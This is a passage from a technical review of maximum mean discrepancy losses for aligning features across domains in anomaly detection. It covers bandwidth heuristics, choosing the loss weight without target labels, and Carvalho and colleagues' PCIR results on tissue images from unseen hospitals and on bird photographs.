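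| σ | MMD², means 2 apart | Slope | Standard errors above zero | MMD², spreads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.052 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.395 | 3.2 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 3.6 | 0.0006 |

At σ = 0.1, only points within a few tenths of each other count as similar. About 4% of the cross-domain pairs are that close, so the gradient on a batch depends on which points happen to be neighbours. At σ = 10, all pairs are almost equally similar and MMD² is close to δ²/σ². The loss then mostly compares means and is barely affected by one domain having twice the spread of the other.

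The middle value, σ = 1, is the best of the three for this shift, but it would fail if the domains started further apart. When the means are 10 apart, the slope is 0.0000002 at σ = 1 and 0.12 at σ = 10. A narrow kernel gives almost no gradient until something else has brought the domains closer together.

A small bandwidth works far worse in higher dimensions. With d = 100 and the means still 2 apart, MMD² is about 10⁻²⁴ at σ = 1 and 0.012 at σ² = 200. Two points in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart, and at σ = 1 their similarity is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The biased estimate on two batches of 32 would be 2/32 = 0.0625, all of it from self-pairs, whether or not the domains differed. Someone watching the training curve might mistake this low, steady loss for a sign that the domains were nearly aligned. At σ = 1 the gradient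 is too small for any loss weight to correct, but at σ² = 200 the slope is about 0.012, which a larger weight can make up for.

### The median heuristic

Researchers usually avoid such failures with the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of samples pooled from both domains. Its origin is unclear. The earliest use Garreau and colleagues know of is from 2009, and the textbook most papers cite for it does not contain it.

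Garreau and colleagues divide the median distance by √2, but others don't. Kernel formulas also vary, so a published bandwidth is hard to interpret without its formula. *Transforming Simulation to Data Without Pairing* (2025), which adjusts simulated physics events to match recorded ones, uses a bandwidth of 0.1 in the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is equivalent to a σ of 0.22 in the formula used here.

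The median heuristic does well on the example with or without the division by √2. In one dimension, the median distance is 1.39, and both versions give an MMD² of 0.56. The maximum over all bandwidths is 0.571, at σ = 1.16. In 100 dimensions, the median squared distance is close to 200. MMD² is 0.012 at σ² = 200 and 0.014, which is about the maximum, at σ² = 100.

Reddi and colleagues show why this happens for Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel. They hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the domains constant while the number of dimensions, d, grows. Distances between points then grow in proportion to √d, and so does the heuristic's bandwidth. With that bandwidth, MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and no other bandwidth makes it shrink more slowly. If the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d, MMD² shrinks exponentially.

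Garreau and colleagues show that, as the samples grow, the median heuristic's value converges to the median of a mixture of the distributions of squared distances within the source, within the target and between the two. When the domains are far apart, the distances form two clusters with a gap between them. The value is then unstable because few pairs have distances near the median.

When the domains are well separated, batch sizes can determine whether the median distance, and therefore the bandwidth, reflects the gap between the domains or the spread within them. Two batches of 32 contain 992 within-domain pairs and 1,024 cross-domain pairs, so the median is one of the shortest cross-domain distances. Increasing the target batch to 64 gives 2,512 within-domain pairs and 2,048 cross-domain pairs, so the median becomes a within-domain distance.

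The heuristic also does less well when the domains differ in spread. Garreau and colleagues compared it with the bandwidth that makes a two-sample test most powerful. The two bandwidths were nearly equal for large shifts in the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, but the heuristic's was too large for changes in variance. They suspect that this is common in tasks where the distributions overlap heavily. An alignment loss pushes the features towards such overlap.

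The median heuristic fails more severely with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, and a Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/γ). Reddi and colleagues show that MMD² is then exponentially small in d at the heuristic's bandwidth, while a bandwidth proportional to d avoids the collapse. The cause appears to be that their proof uses a kernel that sums absolute differences over the coordinates, which grow in proportion to d, but they apply the heuristic to Euclidean distances, which grow in proportion to √d. For two Laplace distributions of scale 1 in 100 dimensions, with means 2 apart along one axis, the median Euclidean distance is about 20, and using it as the bandwidth gives an MMD² of about 0.00005. The median sum of absolute differences is about 150 and gives 0.004, some 75 times as much. (These are exact values, since the approximation that Reddi and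 colleagues print is loose at small bandwidths.) Anyone who changes the kernel should take the median of the distance that the new kernel uses.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, compared the median heuristic with fixed bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. Their test checks whether an outcome has the same distribution in two populations after accounting for other variables, and one version reweights one sample and then applies a linear-time MMD test. They ran three simulated scenarios with sample sizes from 200 to 2,000 and 500 repetitions each. The rate of false rejections stayed near the intended 5% for all six bandwidths. The median heuristic detected real differences about as often as the best fixed bandwidth, and sometimes more often. Bandwidths of 0.1 and 10 did noticeably worse.

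Lee and colleagues nevertheless fixed the bandwidth at 1 in their main experiments, because their theory requires a kernel that does not depend on the data. The choice of estimator sometimes mattered more. In one scenario at the largest sample size, using the same data split, the quadratic test detected the difference in 96% of runs and the linear-time test in 8%.

### Mixtures of bandwidths and selection by test power

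Averaging several kernels protects against a single bad choice, because MMD² under an average of kernels is the average of the separate MMD² values. In the one-dimensional example, an equal average of kernels with σ = 0.1, 1 and 10 gives an MMD² of 0.230. This is well below the 0.562 of the best of the three, but the average still has a useful slope if the domains start 10 apart. In 100 dimensions, five kernels with σ² = 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 give values between 0.004 and 0.014. Their average is 0.0098, about two thirds of the best single kernel's value.

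*Knowledge Distillation and Enhanced Subdomain Adaptation Using Graph Convolutional Network* (2025), on bearing faults, also supports mixing bandwidths, because different bandwidths respond to low-order and high-order moments of the features. The study of simulation-based inference reports good results with a sum of inverse multiquadric kernels. These fall off as a power of distance, far more slowly than a Gaussian, so distant points still attract each other. But a mixture helps only if it covers the scale of the data. In 100 dimensions, kernels with σ between 0.1 and 1 would be almost zero except when a point is paired with itself.

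A more principled method selects the kernel that gives a two-sample test the most power. For the linear-time estimate, power in large samples depends on the ratio of MMD² to the estimate's standard deviation, so the method estimates this ratio on held-out data for each candidate kernel and keeps the kernel with the highest ratio. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) lists versions that tune a weighted mixture of kernels or a kernel built from a neural network. DAN's kernel-weight step applies this idea during training.

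A kernel that works well in a test can work poorly in a training loss. In the one-dimensional table, σ = 10 gives the most reliable detection, at 3.6 standard errors, although its MMD² is a fifteenth of the value at σ = 1. The ratio of MMD² to its standard error can be high even when MMD² is small, because the noise shrinks too. The size of MMD² matters in training because the alignment loss is traded off against a task loss whose size does not change with σ.

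Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) prove an extreme case of this in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*. For a Gaussian kernel and domains that differ only in their means, the power of the linear-time test does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is at least of order √d. In the 100-dimensional example, raising σ² from 200 to 20,000 should therefore leave the test about as powerful, but with a fixed loss weight, the same change removes about 98% of the alignment gradient.

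Raising the weight can undo that, but a test and a loss also have different requirements. A test only needs to detect a difference, whereas a loss must keep supplying a gradient after the largest difference has gone. Suppose training has matched the means but the target still has twice the source's spread. The loss is then only 0.0006 at σ = 10, compared with 0.094 at σ = 1, where training can continue to reduce the difference.

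The formula of Ramdas and colleagues also indicates how noisy the loss is on a small batch. In the 100-dimensional example with 32 points per domain, the mean of the linear-time estimate is only 0.78 standard errors above zero, so about one batch in five gives a negative value. Switching to another large bandwidth doesn't change this, but larger batches or the quadratic-time estimator would help.

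### Why the settings should come from development data

The usual way to choose a bandwidth is to try several and keep the one with the best validation score. Here the score that matters is performance on the target domain, which has no labels, and *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) notes that one cannot cross-validate on the target without them.

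Researchers have often used the target labels anyway. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as an unresolved problem in domain adaptation and notes that several earlier methods chose their settings by target performance. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports every competing method at its best target accuracy, chosen with labels, while selecting its own method's settings without them. This puts the new method at a disadvantage, but the figures don't show how the older methods would perform without labels.

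Choosing a setting on the test domain inflates the reported result even when all settings are equally good. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their test-set estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.84 on average. The extra 0.04 is due to chance and will not carry over when the detector is used.

The median heuristic needs no labels, so computing it on unlabelled target data avoids this problem. Choosing between half and double the median by how well each detects the target anomalies does use labels. A small labelled set from the target, separate from the test data, is a legitimate compromise if authors disclose it. *Selective Prediction Forgetting* takes this approach and cites a recent method whose authors annotated 300 target samples. For a monitor, even 300 may be too few. If 5% of them are anomalies,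 the result depends on 15 anomalies, and an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07. Comparing settings on the same samples reduces the noise, but a difference of two points would still be hard to detect.

### Frozen and recomputed bandwidths

After finding a good bandwidth on development data, one can fix either the bandwidth itself or only the rule that computes it. *HaloFlow II* (2026), which infers the masses of the haloes around galaxies, fixes the bandwidth at σ = 1.0 and the loss weight at 0.5 in all experiments. *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning* (2026) fixes only the rule and recomputes the bandwidth during training. For each draw of up to 1,000 points from each domain, it computes the mean squared distance over all pairs and builds five Gaussian kernels of different widths around that value.

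With a frozen bandwidth, loss values from different epochs are comparable, but the encoder can still lower the loss by shrinking the features, without aligning the domains. In the one-dimensional example at σ = 1, dividing all features by ten reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the distance between the means to 0.2. MMD² depends only on the ratio of feature scale to bandwidth, so this is equivalent to using σ = 10 with the original features, and MMD² drops from 0.562 to 0.038. The means are still two standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier can still tell the domains apart with 84% accuracy.

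Expanding the features also lowers MMD². Multiplying them by ten is equivalent to setting σ = 0.1 and gives 0.089. MMD² peaks when σ is 1.16 times the spread, so a gradient step lowers it by shrinking the features if the frozen bandwidth is above that value and by expanding them if it is below. A bandwidth equal to the initial median distance is above the peak in both the one-dimensional and the 100-dimensional example. Expansion still matters because a classification loss often rewards larger features. In 100 dimensions with σ² frozen at 200, a fourfold expansion cuts MMD² from 0.012 to 0.00015.

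A uniform rescaling does not directly harm a distance-based monitor, because all distances change by the same factor and a threshold set afterwards changes with them. However, the loss curve makes the shift appear to be gone when it remains, so the false alarms that alignment was meant to prevent will continue.

The task loss prevents the features from collapsing completely but does little to stop them from shrinking uniformly. If they shrink tenfold, the next layer can multiply its weights by ten and produce the same predictions. Weight decay discourages this by penalizing large weights.

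Normalising the features before computing MMD deals with the problem more directly. One option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over source and target together. Normalising each domain separately would remove differences in mean and spread before the loss could measure them. Another option is to scale every feature vector to unit length, which stops the encoder from shrinking all the vectors but not from turning them towards one direction. It also discards each vector's length, which some anomaly scores use.

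Recomputing the bandwidth keeps it proportional to the scale of the features, so shrinking them all together no longer changes the loss. However, *Graph Domain Adaptation*, like most code, treats the bandwidth as a constant during backpropagation. Each gradient step is then the same as with a frozen bandwidth and may still shrink or expand the features, even though the next recomputation cancels the resulting reduction in the loss. The features can therefore drift in scale while the loss stays level. The method sets a tiny lower limit on the bandwidth to prevent division by zero if the features collapse. It also holds the sampled source features fixed in the alignment loss, so only the target features supply a gradient. This partly removes the tendency to shrink the features, although the source features still change when the weights of an encoder shared by both domains change.

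Recomputing the bandwidth on every batch causes other problems. The bandwidth varies with the sample, so loss values from different epochs or models are no longer on the same scale. Anomalies in the target batch can also distort the bandwidth, especially if the rule uses a mean. Suppose 1% of the points are ten times as far from everything else as ordinary points are from one another. About 2% of the pairs include such a point, and each of those pairs has a squared distance 100 times the usual one, so the mean squared distance roughly triples while the median barely changes.

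These difficulties do not arise in *REGMMD* (Alquier and Gerber, 2025), software that fits statistical models by minimising the MMD between the model and a data set, with the median heuristic as the default bandwidth. The observed data are fixed, so the fit cannot improve by shrinking them. In an alignment loss, both samples pass through an encoder that is still being trained, so the heuristic needs closer checking.

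When MMD is used as a monitor, the best compromise is probably to normalise the features over both domains, set the bandwidth from the median on development data and keep it fixed for long stretches of training. If the feature scale still drifts, one can recompute the bandwidth at set intervals, such as once per epoch, and record each new value.

### Choosing the loss weight without target labels

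The weight λ is harder to set than the bandwidth, because no property of the features indicates a sensible value. Choosing the λ with the lowest final MMD would favour the largest λ. Validation on source data will often favour λ = 0 instead, because alignment does little for source performance and may reduce it.

With several labelled domains, leave-one-domain-out validation comes closer to the real task. The developer treats each domain in turn as the target, hiding its labels during training and using them afterwards to score the result. The developer then uses the λ with the best average score for the real target. This works to the extent that the shifts among the development domains resemble the shift to the real target. A drawback is that each trial trains on one domain fewer than the final model does.

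Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made model selection a central question in 2020 with DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on domains absent from training. They compared three ways of selecting a model: held-out data from the training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation, and test-domain labels. They argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. With equal tuning, plain training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods. MMD, which there aligns the training domains with one another, averaged about three points below plain training. Most of the gap came from DomainNet, the largest of the seven data sets, where MMD reached about 23% accuracy and plain training about 41%. Covariance matching did slightly better than plain training on average, so the poor result does not extend to alignment in general. DomainBed provides no target data for training,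 so its results may not carry over to a loss that uses such data.

Later benchmarks concentrate on selection for domain adaptation itself. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) describes earlier work, from a study by Musgrave and colleagues with three label-free criteria to SKADA-Bench, which adds more kinds of data but emphasises shallow methods. It observes that most of this work selects among versions of one algorithm, while a hospital must also decide which algorithm to use. Its evaluation covers 13 label-free criteria and ten deep adaptation algorithms on medical images, with shifts between imaging methods, institutions and patient groups.

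Most label-free criteria assume that target inputs belong to known and reasonably common classes. InfoMax, one of two criteria in the study of quantum data, rewards predictions that are confident on each input but varied over the whole target set. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For a detector with two outputs, normal and anomalous, this strongly favors flagging half of all inputs, even when anomalies are rare. On data with 1% anomalies, a perfect and fully confident detector scores 0.056, while one that confidently flags half of the inputs scores 0.693, the maximum. The nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities), which *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation* uses for selection, has the same bias.

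Ensemble-based validation, the other criterion in the quantum study, picks the candidate that agrees most with the consensus of all candidates. It does not require balanced classes, but if most candidates have learned to treat anomalies as normal, it will pick one that does the same.

A different approach estimates the target error itself. You, Wang and colleagues first presented Deep Embedded Validation in 2019 and describe it in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026). The method builds on importance weighting. It weights the error on each labelled source example by the ratio of target density to source density at its features, then averages the weighted errors, so source examples that resemble target data count for more. It computes the ratio on the adapted features, which keeps the variance of the estimate bounded, and reduces the variance further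 with a control variate (a correction based on a quantity whose average is known).

The estimate is unbiased only if inputs with the same features have the same labels in both domains. Alignment can break this condition by moving target anomalies onto the features of normal source data, which is the case a monitor's developer worries about. When this happens, the two densities match, all the weights are close to one, and the method returns roughly the source error, just as it would if the target contained no anomalies.

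Some methods avoid a single fixed weight. *Transforming Simulation to Data Without Pairing* learns the weight during training, under a constraint that keeps a second loss below a limit the developer must still choose. The study of bearing faults raises the weight gradually from a low value, so that the network first learns fault features from the labelled source data. This schedule is sensible when training starts from random features, because aligning them would mean little, but the developer still has to justify the final weight.

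For a monitor, leave-one-domain-out validation with real anomalies in each development domain is the most reliable of these options. If only one labelled domain exists, the developer can create artificial target domains by changing the lighting, noise or sensor settings, but the chosen weight may suit only those changes. Label-free criteria can still rule out settings under which the network has collapsed.

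### A protocol

1. Divide the data before training. Set aside at least one labelled domain, with anomalies, as a pretend target for development. Split the real target into an unlabelled part for alignment and a later part for testing.
2. Train an encoder without alignment and decide how to normalise its features. Compute the median distance between normal development samples within one domain, using the distance in the kernel. Restricting it to one domain avoids the jump that batch sizes can cause.
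3. Fix a mixture of about five bandwidths, with σ² running from a quarter of the squared median to four times that value. Decide now whether the bandwidth stays frozen or changes at set intervals.
4. Choose λ on the pretend target from a short list that includes zero. Score each value by AUROC and also by the false-alarm rate at a threshold set beforehand, because AUROC can hide a uniform rise in scores. With several development domains, rotate them and average.
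5. Write down every setting, including the stopping rule, before looking at any target labels. Then train on the real target with several random seeds and score the test part once.

Authors should report the kernel formula, bandwidths, estimator, batch sizes, normalisation and value of λ, along with how many settings they tried and which data they used to choose among them. They should also report the result for λ = 0 beside the aligned result, using the same encoder and seeds for both. If they also ran a search with target labels, they can report its result separately as an upper reference.

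Papers should report the spread of the features before and after training, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart, so that readers can judge whether alignment took place. In the shrinking example, the spread would fall by a factor of ten and the accuracy would stay at 84%, so readers would see that the improvement was false. If the accuracy falls towards 50%, the domains have become harder to tell apart, but only a test on labelled anomalies can show whether the monitor still detects what it should.

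## Tissue images from unseen hospitals: aligning only the normal samples

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether an MMD loss helps anomaly detectors. Their most realistic data set, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to flag patches with tumour. The hospitals differ in how they stain slides and capture images, and in which patients they treat. Carvalho and colleagues trained detectors on tumour-free patches from two or three hospitals, then tested them on patches with and without tumour from all five.

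Unlike DAN, this method uses no data from the target hospital. The loss aligns patches from the training hospitals with one another, as in the mosquito study. Every training patch is known to be normal, which avoids the contamination that can occur with unlabelled target data. However, someone has to check the patches first and record which hospital each one came from.

Carvalho and colleagues call their loss term partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR):

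Ω = Σ MMD(P(Z | W = 0, E = e), P(Z | W = 0, E = e′)), where the sum is over all pairs of different environments e and e′.

Z denotes the features, E the environment (here, the hospital), and W is 0 for normal inputs and 1 for anomalies. The detector's loss replaces DAN's classification loss, and λ again weights the penalty. The published settings include λ but no kernel bandwidth, so another team could not reproduce the penalty's strength from λ alone.

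### Why invariant features can still miss anomalies

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the main risk with three-dimensional points. Normal points satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ = x₂ ≤ 1, and x₃ identifies the environment. All training points have x₃ = 0. One encoder keeps only x₁, a second keeps x₁ and x₂, and a third keeps all three coordinates.

The table shows the scores a nearest-neighbour monitor would compute with each encoder if the training points filled the whole normal segment. A good monitor gives the normal point a low score and the anomaly a higher one.

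| Coordinates kept | Score of normal point (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Score of anomaly (0.5, 0.7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0.14 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0.14 |

The third encoder is informative but not invariant, and it scores a harmless point from a new environment seven times as high as a real anomaly. The first is invariant but discards the coordinate that reveals the anomaly. Only the second is both invariant and informative. If the training data included normal points with x₃ = 1, an MMD penalty would be positive for the third encoder but zero for the other two.

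Carvalho and colleagues therefore also require the features to keep as much information about the input as possible. They argue that most detectors already meet this requirement through their own training losses, which reward reconstructing an input or telling inputs apart.

Their example suggests that this may not be enough. On normal data x₂ always equals x₁, so an encoder that keeps only x₁ loses nothing about the normal points, and no loss computed only on normal data penalizes it for dropping x₂. In practice, a pretrained encoder may help, because it already computes many features that vary little among normal inputs. The type of score also matters. An autoencoder that keeps only x₁ would rebuild the anomaly's first two coordinates as (0.5, 0.5), and the error of 0.2 in the second coordinate would reveal the anomaly. Lost information is most dangerous when the monitor uses only the features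 and doesn't compare them with the input.

### Whole distributions or one label at a time

PCIR compares normal samples with each other because of a causal argument. Carvalho and colleagues divide an input into content, which determines whether the input is an anomaly, and style, such as staining. The environment affects style but not content, so an invariant encoder must depend on content alone.

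They then prove how such an encoder's features are distributed across environments. If the environment is unrelated to how common anomalies are, the features have the same distribution in every environment, so it makes sense to align whole distributions (marginal alignment). If a hidden cause links the two, as when one hospital treats more advanced cases, the features need to match only among inputs with the same label (conditional alignment).

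For example, suppose an ideal feature is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour, and that 10% of patches at one hospital and 40% at another contain tumour. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the MMD² between the two hospitals' whole feature distributions is 0.071, although the encoder is perfect. To reduce the MMD² to zero without changing the first hospital's features, the encoder would have to give three quarters of the second hospital's tumour patches the value 0. If the loss compares normal patches with normal patches and tumour patches with tumour patches, it is already zero.

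An anomaly detector can use only the first of those two comparisons because its training data contain no anomalies, which is why Carvalho and colleagues call the method "partial".

Their theorem builds on 2021 work by Veitch and colleagues, who showed that the right condition depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives an example of each. Diabetic eye disease changes how a photograph of the retina looks, so the label causes the features. If a clinic tends to leave the lights on for patients with poor eyesight, brightness becomes associated with disease, and the features should match within each label. A product review causes readers to judge it helpful or not, so the features cause the label, and whole distributions should match. Tumour detection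 resembles the retina example, as does telling cats from dogs, where *DISCO* (2025) treats the label as causing the image.

Choosing the wrong condition can remove information a monitor needs. Suppose half of the posts on each of two websites are harmful. Moderators on the first site approve only the harmless posts, while those on the second also approve half of the harmful ones. If "normal" means approved, all normal posts on the first site are harmless, compared with two thirds on the second. Aligning only the normal posts would push the encoder to remove the difference between harmful and harmless posts. Aligning all posts would not do this damage, because the full distributions of the two sites already match. PCIR is therefore risky where people decide what counts as normal and their standards differ between environments.

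Even under the right condition, matching distributions does not guarantee invariance. Suppose a content feature lies between 0 and 1 for normal tissue and near 3 for tumours. An encoder could leave it unchanged for one hospital's stain and cap it at 1 for the other's. The normal features would still match exactly, and PCIR would be zero, but every tumour patch from the second hospital would look normal. Nothing in training specifically favours this encoder, but the penalty does not prevent it.

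Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that aligning only the normal samples is enough when being an anomaly does not affect style. Their example is a detector for one handwritten digit on coloured backgrounds. An encoder that learns to ignore background colour for that digit should ignore it for other digits too. Tissue may not meet this condition. If tumours change how strongly tissue takes up stain, an encoder that has learned to ignore staining may lose some of the evidence for them.

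### Results on unseen hospitals

Carvalho and colleagues added PCIR to six detectors:

- STFPM trains a student network to imitate a fixed, pretrained teacher on normal images, and scores an image by how far the two disagree.
- Reverse Distillation also uses a fixed teacher, but its student rebuilds the teacher's features from a compressed version.
- CFA adapts pretrained features to the new data and measures the distance to stored clusters of normal features.
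- MeanShift fine-tunes a pretrained encoder so that normal images gather together, then uses nearest-neighbour distances.
- CSI trains from scratch and treats heavily altered images as stand-ins for anomalies.
- Red PANDA uses labels for known nuisance factors to remove them from the features, then uses nearest-neighbour distances.

The table gives the mean AUROC over five random seeds, without and with PCIR, after training on three hospitals. The paper labels the last training hospital e3 and the two unseen ones e4 and e5.

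| Detector | Batch size | e3 (training) | e4 (unseen) | e5 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 16 | 0.628 → 0.623 | 0.559 → 0.561 | 0.643 → 0.644 |
| Reverse Distillation | 32 | 0.781 → 0.799 | 0.707 → 0.714 | 0.710 → 0.715 |
| STFPM | 32 | 0.782 → 0.796 | 0.771 → 0.782 | 0.735 → 0.759 |
| MeanShift | 32 | 0.681 → 0.739 | 0.739 → 0.747 | 0.690 → 0.731 |
| CSI | 64 | 0.548 → 0.613 | 0.571 → 0.624 | 0.541 → 0.611 |
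| Red PANDA | 128 | 0.651 → 0.761 | 0.751 → 0.770 | 0.641 → 0.751 |

PCIR raised all twelve scores on unseen hospitals, but by very different amounts. Red PANDA gained 11 points on e5, while the changes for CFA and Reverse Distillation were smaller than the variation between seeds. The choice of detector mattered about as much as PCIR. On e5, STFPM without PCIR scored 0.735, slightly above MeanShift with it. Carvalho and colleagues tuned the detectors only modestly, so some of the large gains may partly reflect weak baselines.

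PCIR also helped on e3, a hospital in the training data, where it improved the six detectors by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 on e4 and 4.2 on e5. Without PCIR, every detector did worse on e3 than on the other two training hospitals. Alignment may mainly help with hospitals that look unusual, whether or not the detector has seen them before. Carvalho and colleagues' more general explanation is that ignoring style also makes features less sensitive to noise.

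Batch size may explain some of the variation in gains between detectors. Averaged over the two unseen hospitals, CFA gained about 0.2 points with batches of 16, the three detectors with batches of 32 gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and CSI and Red PANDA gained over 6 points with larger batches. A batch of 16 spread over three hospitals has only about five patches from each, so its MMD estimate is very noisy. This is only a hypothesis, because the detectors differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by changing only the batch size.

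Each of these AUROCs is computed within a single hospital, so they don't show how many false alarms a threshold set at the training hospitals would cause at a new one. Alignment should help most with that problem, so the experiment may understate its benefit. The best AUROC on e5 is only 0.759.

The paper also reports results after training on two hospitals, but it gives identical numbers and error margins for a separate experiment on handwritten digits. At least one set must be wrong, so neither is reliable evidence. The numbers probably belong to the tissue experiment, because both sets include results for CFA, which Carvalho and colleagues say they could not get to work on the digits.

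### A background that is rare in training

The second realistic test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. Water birds are normal and land birds are anomalies. The training set has 3,498 water birds on land but only 184 on water, so a detector can learn to treat a land background as a sign that an image is normal. Carvalho and colleagues tested separately on each background and called the water images out-of-distribution, although 5% of the training images have that background.

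PCIR raised all six scores on water backgrounds. Reverse Distillation improved most, from 0.617 to 0.723, and Red PANDA least, from 0.691 to 0.721. CFA rose from 0.705 to 0.759, so the penalty can affect CFA even though CFA did not improve on tissue. Scores on land backgrounds also rose, by 1.0 to 6.1 points.

Some of this improvement could come from how the batches were sampled rather than from the MMD penalty. A random batch of 32 training images would contain only one or two with water, too few for MMD. If Carvalho and colleagues drew more water images for this reason, that alone might have helped. They don't report a run with balanced batches and λ = 0, which would separate the two effects.

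This control is more important because they also found that even λ = 0.001 did better than no penalty on the synthetic images described below. Either the MMD term was large compared with the detector's own loss, or something else changed when they added the term.

### Too much weight

Carvalho and colleagues tried λ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on altered versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Every detector's performance rose with λ and then fell. They attribute the fall to features that no longer distinguish between inputs. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every input to the same point.

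The paper illustrates this with two-dimensional maps of MeanShift's features for the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours. At λ = 0, the colours form separate groups. At λ = 5, the colours mix while the digits stay apart. At λ = 150, the digits overlap too. The maps come from t-SNE, which can distort distances, and the paper gives no AUROC for λ = 150, so they illustrate the collapse but don't measure how much it harms detection.

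The best weight also varied widely. For STFPM, it was 100 on tissue, 1 on digits and 0.1 on clothing. For STFPM and CFA on tissue, it was the largest value tried, so a larger one might have worked better. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a simple search is enough to find a good weight, but in describing the search, they do not say whether they judged the candidates on validation data or on the test environments. Either way, a search by AUROC needs labelled anomalies.

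Even a well-chosen weight can slightly reduce performance when the data has not shifted. In the clothing experiment, the test images undergo up to four cumulative changes, to hue, texture, lightness and position. The table gives AUROC without and with PCIR.

| Detector | No shift | One change | Four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.752 → 0.733 | 0.530 → 0.601 | 0.516 → 0.546 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.737 → 0.740 | 0.660 → 0.689 | 0.543 → 0.564 |
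| MeanShift | 0.751 → 0.764 | 0.701 → 0.742 | 0.643 → 0.703 |
| CSI | 0.691 → 0.681 | 0.629 → 0.661 | 0.542 → 0.599 |
| Red PANDA | 0.729 → 0.715 | 0.693 → 0.690 | 0.614 → 0.642 |

Three of the five detectors lost between 1.0 and 1.9 points on unshifted images. These losses are close to the variation between seeds, and the gains of 2 to 6 points after four changes outweigh them if such changes are common. But PCIR did not make the detectors robust. STFPM fell from 0.752 to 0.530 after a change of hue, and the penalty recovered less than a third of that drop.

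### Other routes to the same goal

A developer who can imitate the expected shifts does not need MMD. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, alter each normal image in several ways and train Reverse Distillation to compute similar features for the original and its altered copies. They leave out alterations, such as shearing, that could turn a normal image into an anomaly. Their method, GNL, needs no record of which environment an image came from.

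This requirement is stricter than PCIR's because it compares two versions of the same image, whereas MMD compares only groups. It would rule out an encoder that matches the groups while changing individual images. Wang and Veitch prove that if the alterations cover every possible change of style and never change content, this kind of training finds the best invariant predictor regardless of causal direction. They add that real alterations rarely meet both conditions. For instance, changing a bird's colour may turn it into another species. Carvalho and colleagues object that one might imitate a hospital's stain, but not its patients' ages and other illnesses.

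At test time, GNL also moves the new image's feature values in the network's early layers part of the way, usually half, towards those of a randomly chosen normal training image. It pairs the values by rank, smallest with smallest and so on, which keeps the spatial pattern while making the range of values more normal. This should remove differences in style, but it could also weaken an anomaly that consists of unusual values.

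In one test, Cao and colleagues trained on photographs of one kind of object and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. GNL raised the AUROC of Reverse Distillation from 61.1% to 65.6% on paintings, from 60.3% to 68.0% on cartoons and from 55.1% to 62.4% on sketches. It also raised the AUROC on photographs from 81.5% to 87.7%, although the test-time adjustment alone lowered it slightly. In another test, they trained on plain digits and tested on digits with coloured backgrounds. GNL raised the score from 58.1% to 70.9% on the coloured backgrounds but lowered it by 2 points on the plain digits. On blurred images of industrial products, GNL scored about a point lower than the unmodified detector. Neither study compared GNL with PCIR on the same data.

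Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) instead leave the encoder unchanged and discard some of its features. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, they measure how much the distribution of each pretrained feature differs between training environments, then drop the features that differ most. Unlike a large λ, this cannot make the remaining features collapse. But because they score each feature separately, they can miss a difference that appears only in how two features vary together.

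The largest gain Smeu and colleagues report, 8 points, only brought a nearest-neighbour detector on satellite images up to chance, from 41.9% to 49.9%. A better example is a synthetic set of objects pasted onto landscapes, where keeping 30% of the features raised another nearest-neighbour detector from 79.8% to 85.1%. With features from BLIP-2, a stronger encoder, the gain on the same images was only 0.1 points, from 96.7% to 96.8%. These figures are optimistic because Smeu and colleagues report the best result over all the shares of features they tried.

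An earlier method from the same group pretrains the encoder on a separate classification task, with a loss that encourages invariance across environments. This requires extra labels that anomaly detection data usually lack. When Carvalho and colleagues tried it on the altered digits and clothing, all the detectors did much worse than with ordinary pretraining, and worse than with PCIR. An encoder trained to be invariant for one task may discard information that the detector needs for another.

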